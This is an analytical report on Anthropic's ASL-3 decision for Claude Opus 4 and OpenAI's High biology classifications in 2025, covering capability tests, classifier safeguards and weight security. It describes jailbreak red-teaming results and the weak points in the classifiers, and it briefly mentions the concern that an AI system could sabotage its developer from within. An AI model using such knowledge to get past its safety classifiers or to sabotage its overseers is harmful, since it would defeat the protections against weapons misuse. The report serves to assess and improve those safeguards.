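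The results on the knowledge questions are less reassuring than they look. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and outside experts graded the models' answers against those of people with relevant PhDs. Opus 4 beat the PhD holders on 17, well short of the threshold of 27. But a model exactly as good as the PhD holders would beat them on about half the questions, as Opus 4 did. CBRN-3 concerns help for people with a basic science degree, and an adviser at that level might be very useful to them. Stein-Perlman called this threshold absurd too.

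Anthropic also said the scoring was unreliable because people did it by hand. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) pointed out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that Anthropic published no sample question, even a redacted one, so readers cannot tell whether a high score requires recall of facts or the ability to plan.

Anthropic treated SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test as saturated because every recent Claude model beat the expert average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the highest recorded score was o3's 43.8%, so models could still improve a lot. The disagreement is partly about the test's purpose, since the test cannot show that a model is harmless once the model outscores the experts, but it can still measure progress. Opus 4 scored only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

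LAB-Bench is a public benchmark of practical laboratory skills in biology. Opus 4 reached human level in understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning, but did much worse at interpreting figures. Anthropic had set its threshold at human level on all four skills, so the model stayed below it. In February, however, Anthropic had said that the benchmark was saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. Stein-Perlman noticed that the company used it again in May without mentioning this. The poor result on figures is also weak reassurance, because a human user can look at the figures.

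Specialists' impressions may have mattered more than any of these scores. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from anything they had tested before. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also tested Opus 4 before release, but Anthropic included none of their findings in the system card.

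### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

The advance decision covered only the most advanced model, so test results clearly determined the outcome only for Sonnet 4. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4 had improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not by enough to need ASL-3. The uplift trial is the best evidence for this, because Sonnet 4's 1.70× is well below 2.8× and close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rescored 1.53×. Deloitte's specialists judged Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

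On both virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic wrote only that the model remained below the rule-in threshold, but a company that has to show a model is safe should compare it with the rule-out threshold. Sonnet 4 also matched Opus 4 on the knowledge questions and outscored the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. The uplift trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic disclosed this and planned more testing, but did not expect the result to change its decision.

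Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic never explained how it had reached its conclusion. The company repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but a weaker model could still be dangerous. Anthropic also did not say which tests its judgement mainly depended on.

From what Anthropic did publish, a reader can infer the argument that Sonnet 4 is acceptable at ASL-2 because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was, and Sonnet 4 is only slightly more capable. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on the February judgement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not clear-cut either. That model had scored 69.7% on the long virology task that Anthropic used at the time, and the company had conceded that this result alone could not rule ASL-3 out. One Anthropic employee, working with a version of the model, had written a plan that scored 91%. The strongest evidence against needing ASL-3 was that no participant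 in those trials had produced a convincing plan without critical failures. That was still true in May, even of the people using Opus 4, so it cannot explain why Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ended up at different levels.

Sonnet 4 was probably less dangerous than Opus 4, and the trial's figures showed a real margin. But the published case that it was far enough below the threshold is thin.

### How Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

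Anthropic also had to check that Opus 4 had not reached the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns help for state weapons programmes. It used three kinds of evidence and concluded that the model was still far from this level.

SecureBio supplied "creative biology" questions about engineering harmless organisms, as a safe way to test the ability to invent new threats. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41 ± 0.1 and Sonnet 4 0.37 ± 0.08. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 0.10, so all three models probably outperformed experts, and nobody knew what score would indicate danger. Anthropic took the lack of improvement as weak evidence against a jump in ability. It warned that such comparisons can hide a gradual crossing of a danger threshold, since each model performs much like the one before it. The same warning applies to the case for keeping Sonnet 4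 at ASL-2.

When Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question, Opus 4's score rose to 0.81. The company preferred the average, arguing that an attacker could not tell which answer was right. That argument is fair, but it is not easy to reconcile with the virology tasks, where Anthropic reported results over five attempts.

Faculty.ai helped design six computational tasks in analysing and engineering pathogens. All the models fell clearly below the rule-out line on four of them. On one of the other two, half of the outputs from the two new models scored above the line, and on the other a substantial number did. Anthropic discounted some of the high scores because models had found answers in the published literature instead of working them out. In a separate test, one expert spent two days discussing weapons ideas with versions of the models that had no safety training. The expert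 found some uplift in at least one place, but no overall improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This is not much evidence for a conclusion that Anthropic stated with confidence. The conclusion is still plausible, because a state programme already employs experts, and a model must add much more to make a difference to them than to a novice. Anthropic had another reason to hope for a clear answer. It acknowledged that it had not yet specified ASL-4 safeguards in its policy, so if it had been unable to rule out the threshold, it would have needed to meet a standard it had not written.

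Biology was the only reason Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, its threshold for AI research, would also have required ASL-3 security, but the model was well short of it. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 hard software problems, below the cutoff of half. It exceeded the 20% cutoff on one data-cleaning task, succeeding in 15 of 46 runs, and Anthropic then retired that test as saturated. It scored 0.355 on a set of research tasks where any score below 0.6 meant the model had not reached the threshold. None of the four staff members who tried it on their own work thought it could replace a junior researcher.

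The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored higher on those research tasks, at 0.440. Anthropic suspected that some of the gap arose because it had tuned the prompts for the older model. Stein-Perlman argued that companies often fail to elicit what their models can do. On a set of research-engineering problems, an older Claude model had scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests and 0.51 in tests by the organisation METR. Weak elicitation makes any finding that a model lacks an ability less certain, including the findings on ASL-4 and on Sonnet 4. It does not cast doubt on the ASL-3 decision for Opus 4, because better prompting could only have raised the scores.

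Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattack capability, so the cyber test results could not trigger any safeguards. Opus 4 solved two of four challenges that required breaking into several networked machines, and Sonnet 4 solved one. Each solved 22 of 39 problems from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. On three larger simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did generally better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten two of the three.

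### Whether the evidence justified the activation

Ho and Berg considered the activation largely justified, although they thought the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. These judgements are compatible because Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on showing safety.

Ho and Berg also had doubts about tests other than the uplift trial. Most of the public biology benchmarks they examined had saturated within about two years. Some were also artificial. One part of LAB-Bench, for example, consists of published protocols into which the test's designers inserted errors, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. The more realistic tests were mostly private, and Ho and Berg found so little published about them that they had to rely on the companies' account of what the results meant. They accepted that some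 secrecy is necessary in this field, but they saw no danger in publishing details such as the range of possible scores in the uplift trial.

Anthropic's reporting compared well with its competitors'. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for o3, and found that only Anthropic gave specific risk thresholds for individual tests. Reed and colleagues checked three companies' reports against a standard for describing chemical and biological benchmarks. The standard does not cover uplift trials or red-teaming. Anthropic's report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-described test. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. None of the three companies stated what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

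If nobody knows what result would have cleared Opus 4, "we could not rule it out" is compatible with almost any set of scores. That omission also exposes a weakness in Ho and Berg's argument. They supported the activation largely because existing tests reveal so little, but the same tests revealed just as little about Sonnet 4. Taken alone, this reasoning would put nearly every capable model under ASL-3.

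Opus 4's own results provide a firmer justification. Its uplift was too close to Anthropic's threshold for a trial of that size to distinguish the two, it passed the rule-in threshold on one virology task, and specialists who had tested earlier models noticed a difference. This evidence is enough to defeat the case for staying at ASL-2, though it comes nowhere near proving that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. Ho and Berg's conclusion therefore holds up, but for a narrower reason than the general weakness of the tests.

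Companies' incentives make the decision somewhat more credible. Ho and Berg noted that a developer reporting its own results has a motive to test lightly or understate danger, because safeguards cause friction. Anthropic's finding went against that motive. However, the company may also gain from a reputation for caution, and it had committed to the safeguards before the results came in.

The May evidence included no test of whether a novice could do the physical work. Anthropic disclosed in September that it had run a small laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people attempted fairly basic biology procedures, some with an earlier Claude model and some with only the internet. It saw no sign that the model helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, even without the model, which hints that the need for hands-on skill may be a weaker barrier than sceptics suppose. The trial was too small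 and its tasks too easy to settle either question.

Anthropic was by then co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study, and later trials with novices would test the question more directly. Ho and Berg had warned that even these trials can exaggerate a model's help if the organisers supply a laboratory that an attacker would have to find, or understate it if the volunteers have less time and determination than a real attacker. In September Anthropic still described ASL-3 as a precaution and had applied it only to the Opus 4 family.

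## The ASL-3 safeguards and how they were tested, May 2025

To release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic had to argue in writing that its defences would withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that most attackers could not steal the model's weights. It published a good deal of test evidence for the first claim, but mainly a list of security measures for the second.

### Why the target is universal jailbreaks

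Anthropic's policy sets no numerical threshold for how robust the defences must be. Anthropic read the standard as a duty to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone build and use a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that the wording could be read more strictly, for example as a duty to guard against unlikely routes as well or to stop every attempt. It rejected those readings because the drawbacks would be out of proportion to the benefits. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find a jailbreak that worked across a whole subject, and the company saw its task as ending that.

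The novice in Anthropic's threat model needs dozens of answers over weeks or months and cannot tell a correct technical answer from a plausible wrong one, so the source has to be reliable. It also has to give detailed help with nearly every step, because one gap can stop the project. A jailbreak that works on only one question would leave the novice stuck at the next. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced the main safeguard, therefore concluded that the priority should be universal jailbreaks, which reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain.

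Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model of a project that needs many steps. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, because their best tester had answered six questions out of ten, and otherwise gets only partial information. If partial information were useless, the attacker would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting through ten steps and about a 0.004% chance of getting through twenty. The model is generous to the safeguards because it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, whereas a real attacker could retry a failed question or look for the answer elsewhere.

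Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) acknowledges that the measures do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks, or to hide single facts that are easy to find, such as a nerve agent's chemical formula. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked its testers for a universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some questions would also expose worrying gaps. His objection has some force, because experts Anthropic consulted had said that the work often has one or more bottleneck steps. A jailbreak that worked only on a bottleneck might help an attacker more than a dozen easy answers. The classifiers also block some questions much more reliably than others. In Sharma and colleagues' test, more than 30 reports included a successful answer to the easiest question, but only four included one to the hardest.

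### The layers of defence

The main defence on Claude Opus 4 is Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models that check prompts (the input classifier) and answers (the output classifier). To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and legitimate uses that come close to the prohibited ones. In the published method, a helpful-only model then writes large numbers of example questions and answers for each category. The researchers translate and rephrase these examples, recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and add harmless material so that the classifiers learn not to block ordinary science. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

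The output classifier has to act before Claude finishes an answer, since users see the text as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a set limit. A stop is final, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. Training on the highest estimate alone can be unstable, because only one token in each answer then provides a learning signal. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained on a blend:

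score = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

They raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

On a sample of prompts from the paper's test, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with ordinary safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Ordinary safety training made little difference, since a helpful-only model gave a harmful enough answer only about 16% of the time. That rate was probably low because testers had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers. The output classifier judged answers without seeing the questions, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later identified as a vulnerability.

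Refusals of ordinary users' requests fell sharply during development. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to computing costs, but it covered only chemical weapons. The improved method wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic when it used the prototype's broader constitution. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for the classifiers it deployed in May and said only that it expected errors to affect a narrow range of traffic.

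Anthropic also disclosed in a footnote that the deployed classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 still relied on older measures, such as refusal training, for the other three.

Anthropic designed the other layers on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the classifiers. Slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards. They can reveal that people are using a jailbreak and show how often the live classifiers fail, but they run too late to block an answer. Through a bug bounty, Anthropic pays outside testers $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks. It calculated that the top reward comes to $520 an hour if a good jailbreak takes 50 hours to find. Anthropic also hires threat-intelligence firms to watch public forums and black markets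 for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

Anthropic can exempt customers who have a legitimate need for material that the classifiers block. It first checks that the organisation is genuine, has basic security in place and has followed the usage policy. It continues to monitor exempt customers and can switch the classifiers back on.

When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can use a language model to write many variations of the attack and then retrain the classifiers on them. To test this, the company took about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming and split them by date. Training on variations of the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, but deploying it could take days.

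The test was relatively easy because both halves came from one group attacking one system, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones. Anthropic said the method works less well on unfamiliar kinds of attack. Retraining also raised the share of harmless questions wrongly blocked in a graduate-level biology set from 17.9% to 21.5%. Even at the lower rate, biologists had much more reason than most users to want an exemption. Anthropic thought that more harmless biology in the training data would probably reduce these errors.

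### What the tests found

| Test | What testers attacked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Invited testers, 2024 | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No report answered all ten questions |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | Earlier classifiers, for chemical weapons | Of 339 people who passed the first question, four answered all eight |
| Known jailbreak techniques applied to 25 biology questions | Release-candidate classifiers | Blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts |
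| Replay of attacks from an earlier bug bounty | Release-candidate classifiers | Blocked 98.3%, against 93.1% for the previous system |
| Bug bounty and other red-teaming before release | Classifiers close to release | Several jailbreaks, most giving much poorer answers; no counts published |
| Planning trial with 24 novices | A safeguarded model and one known jailbreak | Jailbreak users did no better than people with only the internet |

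In the first of these tests, Anthropic invited 405 people, 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. One seemed to succeed, but it depended on a flaw in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers. The result is impressive, but the tested system refused nearly half of all traffic.

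The public challenge tested a more practical system, whose classifiers did not stop every attack. Four people answered every question. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50 hours. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares its title with the paper, only one of the four used a clearly universal jailbreak, and another was a borderline case.

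Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, which a novice could normally find out only by trying the procedure. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could fix weaknesses as they appeared. Both points are fair, but the challenge lasted only seven days and all four successes came in the last two days, so a longer challenge would probably have produced more.

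Finding a jailbreak took fifty hours, but anyone who reads about it later can skip most of that work. However, Anthropic found that participants had to adapt their strategies to each new question. Even after solving seven questions, they needed at least three more hours of active work on the eighth. The need to adapt a jailbreak hinders a novice who copies one from a forum, though less if the finder also publishes the answers.

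Anthropic also argued that even a successful jailbreak makes the model less useful. In the public challenge, it scored answers by how many expected details they contained, and wrote that the unguarded model's average was "consistently much higher". But on the second question, the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and the unguarded model's answers 4.4. Across all eight questions, the successful jailbreaks recovered about 69% of the unguarded model's points. Participants also moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, as Anthropic acknowledged, so they had no reason to look for better answers. These results show some loss of quality, but perhaps not enough to make the answers useless.

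The trial with 24 novices is stronger evidence that a model can lose its usefulness when jailbroken. The participants had scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience, and they had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Anthropic split them into three groups of eight. One group had only internet search, one had a model with no safeguards, and one had a safeguarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group whose model had no safeguards did significantly better than both other groups, and Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group.

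Anthropic gave the jailbreak group a third day because of technical problems, and it checked that the tool got the model to answer virology questions. Both facts make the poor result more convincing. But each group had eight people, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would degrade the model as much.

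It is uncertain how far any of this applied to Claude Opus 4 at release. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers in its large human tests were not the ones it deployed. The deployed ones were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, so they might be easier to beat. Attackers might also find it easier to get answers to their real questions than to the test questions, and jailbreakers had not yet had much practice against systems of this kind.

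The automated tests did use release-candidate classifiers, but with attacks that were already well known or had been designed for older systems. The score of 98.3% shows that the new classifiers stopped such attacks better than their predecessors did, but not how they would perform against someone who studied them and adapted. The bug bounty before release came closest to testing that, with participants attacking the ASL-3 classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic wrote that this and other red-teaming had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that it had fixes for all of them. It did not publish how many people took part, how long they spent or how many jailbreaks they found, so readers can assess this test less well than the others, although it mattered most for the release.

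Anthropic also ran the classifiers on existing sets of biology questions. They blocked 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% of WMDP, a public benchmark that uses safer questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Both sets leave out the most dangerous questions, so these rates are not necessarily failures. The classifiers blocked all the material from Anthropic's own attack-planning trial, which was closer to the real concern.

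### How often Anthropic expected the defences to fail

Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on 10 to 20 percent of days or less, which is at most 73 days a year. It gave reasons for optimism but did not show how it had reached the figure. It said that such jailbreaks were hard to find, that the bounty and the monitoring would probably reveal them, and that it could usually adjust the classifiers within one to ten days. It also expected fairly few people to look for jailbreaks, because the classifiers block little of what most users want.

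The share of days with a working public jailbreak depends on how often jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. If a typical fix took five days, a new jailbreak about every 50 days would leave the model exposed one day in ten. Under Anthropic's threat model this might be tolerable, because a novice who needs help for weeks would keep losing access. But one long failure could produce the same number of exposed days in a year, and Anthropic acknowledged that a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to repair. Someone who could get a workable plan in a single session would only have to wait for a day when a jailbreak worked. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was less certain against people who need only a little help.

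Anthropic considered six other routes and judged all of them unlikely. An attacker might find or buy a private jailbreak, but would then have to stay ahead of people searching for jailbreaks to claim the bounty. An attacker might also abuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the weights, use a stolen copy that someone else had released, or piece together help from innocent-looking questions. Anthropic said it had designed the classifiers to catch such questions, but this is a statement of intent more than a test result.

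By August 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic had offered decent evidence that its misuse safeguards were fairly robust, but not a complete and valid safety case (*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, 2025). Safeguards are "load-bearing" when the developer no longer claims that the model lacks the dangerous ability, so the claim that the release is safe depends on them. Stein-Perlman's assessment seems fair for the May evidence, which gave Anthropic good grounds to say that universal jailbreaks had become much harder to find, but weaker grounds to say how much harder they were to find on the system it released.

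### Protecting the weights

Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 new security controls. Most were established good practice at other security-conscious companies. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access is temporary. Company laptops run only approved software, and Anthropic sets traps for intruders. Some changes to sensitive code need extra review, while Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

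The most distinctive control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. The weights are large files, so a low enough limit would slow a theft and give Anthropic time to notice it. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days. Anthropic did not publish its actual limits and called the control preliminary. It expected to eventually lower the limits enough that even an intruder deep inside its systems would struggle to remove the weights undetected.

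In its policy, Anthropic anticipated that 5–10% of employees would need to work on security. It reported 5.2%, just within that range, counting "security-adjacent" roles. It also listed remaining work, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", but did not say how many there were or how serious they were.

The policy required Anthropic to have plans for auditing its security. Outside auditors had already reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, and the company held several general security certifications. It also hired specialists to simulate attacks. Unlike the classifier test results, the results of these exercises were not published, so outsiders could not tell whether a simulated thief had come close to the weights. Some secrecy is sensible, since a list of weaknesses would help real thieves, but Anthropic could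 have published an auditor's overall conclusion without revealing how to break in. Stein-Perlman's essay on load-bearing safeguards was harsher about theft than about misuse, arguing that AI companies did not seem to be planning seriously for theft.

### The change of 14 May

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the set of people it had to protect the model weights against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) classifies anyone who has standing access to "systems that process model weights", or can request temporary access, as a sophisticated insider. The ASL-3 standard no longer covers theft by these insiders, but it still covers theft by other insiders. In its version history, Anthropic called the change a minor revision.

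Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The danger behind CBRN-3 arises when many people can use an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For its threshold on automated AI research, which also requires ASL-3 security, Anthropic mainly worried that an AI system could sabotage the company from within, which does not depend on theft.

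The argument about weapons, like Google's case for lighter security, is weaker if an insider publishes the weights, which Anthropic lists as a possible threat. The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. Two-party approval reduces that risk. Anthropic also promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, but that promise was not part of the standard it had to meet before release.

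Critics focused on the timing. If Anthropic's security already met the earlier wording, the company had no obvious reason to change that wording that week. If it did not, Anthropic may have been out of compliance from when it could no longer rule out ASL-3 until the amendment took effect. There are innocent explanations. Anthropic may have had temporary measures in place that gave equal protection, which the policy allowed, or a late review may have shown that the old wording required more than intended. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because Anthropic did not publish an assessment against the earlier wording or say how many employees the new exclusion covered.

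The wording caused a further dispute in November 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably not delivering the protection against corporate espionage teams that it had promised in the policy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres, and Habryka argued that such a team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights without much difficulty. He thought an attempt unlikely, at roughly 6% within a year, and did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless.

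Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including those of its cloud partners, and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, answered that the policy did not cover this threat and that the May amendment made this clear. He doubted that such espionage teams existed, and said his main concern at this level of capability was individuals or small groups of terrorists.

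Karnofsky's answer works only if "insider" includes people at partner companies. Habryka had asked several people, some with security experience, and all of them had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader reading raised the number of excluded people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky disputed this because he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights. The policy instead refers to access to systems that process the weights, and Karnofsky said he had asked around and still was not sure why. He said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Six months after the amendment, people inside and outside Anthropic still disagreed about whom it excluded, though the exchange does not show that the company's security was poor.

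### Who decided that the standard was met

Anthropic's staff wrote reports arguing that the safeguards were sufficient, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, as they did for capability findings. The same two officials settle any unintended ambiguity in the policy, so Anthropic both chose a moderate reading of "robust" and judged that it had met that standard.

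Outsiders contributed evidence to the decision. Security companies and Britain's AI Safety Institute had attacked earlier prototypes, and anyone who could break the classifiers had a financial incentive to report it. But no outside body had to certify the result, and the detailed threat models were redacted from the public report.

The policy also required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk remained acceptable. The report lists indicators to watch, such as public jailbreaks, leaked keys and the number of active bounty hunters, and the Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and correct any meaningful change within 30 days. The report sets no level at which Anthropic would have to restrict the model. The closest it comes is the estimate of one day in five to ten, but Anthropic said only that it would very likely "consider costly remediations" if jailbreaks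 became far more common than that. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year, which checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether the safeguards worked.

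## OpenAI's first High biological classifications, July and August 2025

On 18 June 2025, four weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes safeguards that the company was putting in place before any test result required them. OpenAI conceded that its capability tests rest on hard-to-check assumptions about how someone would develop a weapon, but it considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

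OpenAI added that keeping to its release rule might mean delaying a High model, limiting who could use it, or switching off features. Early versions of the safeguards were already running on models such as o3, and OpenAI had used that experience to improve its filters and human review. Few people are both good at breaking safeguards and able to judge whether an answer about biology is dangerous, so OpenAI paired people skilled at breaking safeguards with biologists for its most sophisticated tests. It told Axios that it basically needed "near perfection" from the system.

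### The cumulative-gains argument

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July, was the first model the company treated as High in biology and chemistry. It belongs to the same family as o3 and combines the abilities of deep research with a browser it can operate and a terminal for running code. OpenAI made the decision on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It reasoned that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High and that the new one was slightly better. It also reasoned that several recent gains could together carry a model over the threshold, even if each might look minor alone.

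This point about method is right, and Anthropic had given a similar warning about comparing Claude models with their predecessors. If each of ten successive releases raised a novice's chance of success by a tenth, no single step would look alarming, but the chance with the tenth model would be about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰). OpenAI's threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so it depends on the total gain since then.

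But this argument is not enough to determine which model in the series should trigger the safeguards, because that depends on where the threshold is and how far below it the series started, and OpenAI had published neither. The same argument would have applied almost as well to o3, whose rating critics already disputed.

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was blunter than the system card. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, quoted him calling the risk "very real". Barak could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections. He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill.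 Nolan also told readers that the High classification meant the model could give novices meaningful help, but OpenAI had not established this and had applied the classification as a precaution.

### What the biology tests showed

The cumulative argument depends on a real gain over o3, but OpenAI's automated tests showed very little. On the 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. On the tacit-knowledge questions, it scored above the 80th-percentile PhD scientist and below the expert consensus, as did every other model tested. It had the highest score on the faulty-protocol test but still fell short of the median scientist's 42%. In April, OpenAI had reported a score of 43% for o3 with browsing on that test, the only result that had put a model above the median scientist. o3's score fell below the median after OpenAI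 removed more contamination, meaning cases where a model could look up the answer.

Eight staff members at SecureBio found a clearer difference. They judged the agent roughly equal to o3 on most tasks but better at those that required finding and combining many sources, and they thought that ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user. Their main numerical evidence came from World-Class Biology, a set of questions that only a few scientists could answer. On ten of these questions, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

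SecureBio chose questions that depend on literature search and that o3 usually gets wrong, so this result can show whether the agent can do some things that o3 cannot, but not how much better it is overall. The sample is also small enough that a model with a 15% chance on each question would get four or more right about one time in twenty. The agent did not show the same advantage on the Virology Capabilities Test, where SecureBio gave it 15 questions that o3 typically fails and it failed them too.

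Two more of SecureBio's tests went wrong because the product apparently changed during testing. The agent began to answer after one short reasoning step instead of a long chain of searches, and it then scored below o3. OpenAI disclosed this, but nobody got a fair measurement of the agent on those questions.

The most informative evidence on novices came from seven biosecurity experts, who each used the helpful-only model for three to five hours. They found that it was about as good as a specialist at answering knowledge questions but less reliable at carrying out tasks with tools. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because those groups already have laboratory experience and judgement. Beginners would still need practical skills. The model also made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

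OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, who are not quite the group that the experts thought would benefit most. But the experts also thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice, and they did not rule that person out. Separately, specialists from Signature Science found no significant help with designing novel weapons.

The results support a small gain, mostly in searching and in combining many steps in one request, which is enough for OpenAI's modest claim. They do not explain why OpenAI classified a model so close to o3 as High when it had not classified o3 that way. The safeguards were nearer to ready in July than in April, and this may have mattered as much as the scores. OpenAI found no comparable gain in cybersecurity, where its first High classifications came later.

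### How OpenAI's safeguards work

Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected a dangerous user to keep probing the model for weeks or months. It worked with outside experts to map the stages of making a weapon from a known respiratory virus, and looked for steps where failure would stop or badly delay the attacker and where AI could help most. OpenAI also designed its safeguards to keep experts from getting direct help with known threats, although the High threshold does not cover such experts.

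It then sorted biological content into three classes. Weaponisation covers help with almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covers detailed help with work such as modifying or growing a self-replicating agent. Vaccine researchers may also need this help. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that would not let anyone run an experiment.

As the first layer of safeguards, OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all weaponisation requests and never to give detailed, actionable help with dual-use work. The dual-use restriction also affects many legitimate biologists.

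Two filters check what gets past the training. A fast topic classifier flags content about biology and sends it to a reasoning monitor, a slower model that classifies the content and determines whether the user may see it. The filters run on all of the agent's traffic and check the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and its final answers.

In addition to the filters, automated systems and human reviewers look for people trying to make a biological threat. OpenAI bans their accounts, tries to stop them from opening new ones, and may inform the police in extreme cases. A rapid-response team is supposed to fix jailbreaks that OpenAI learns about from social media, its own traffic, or a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks.

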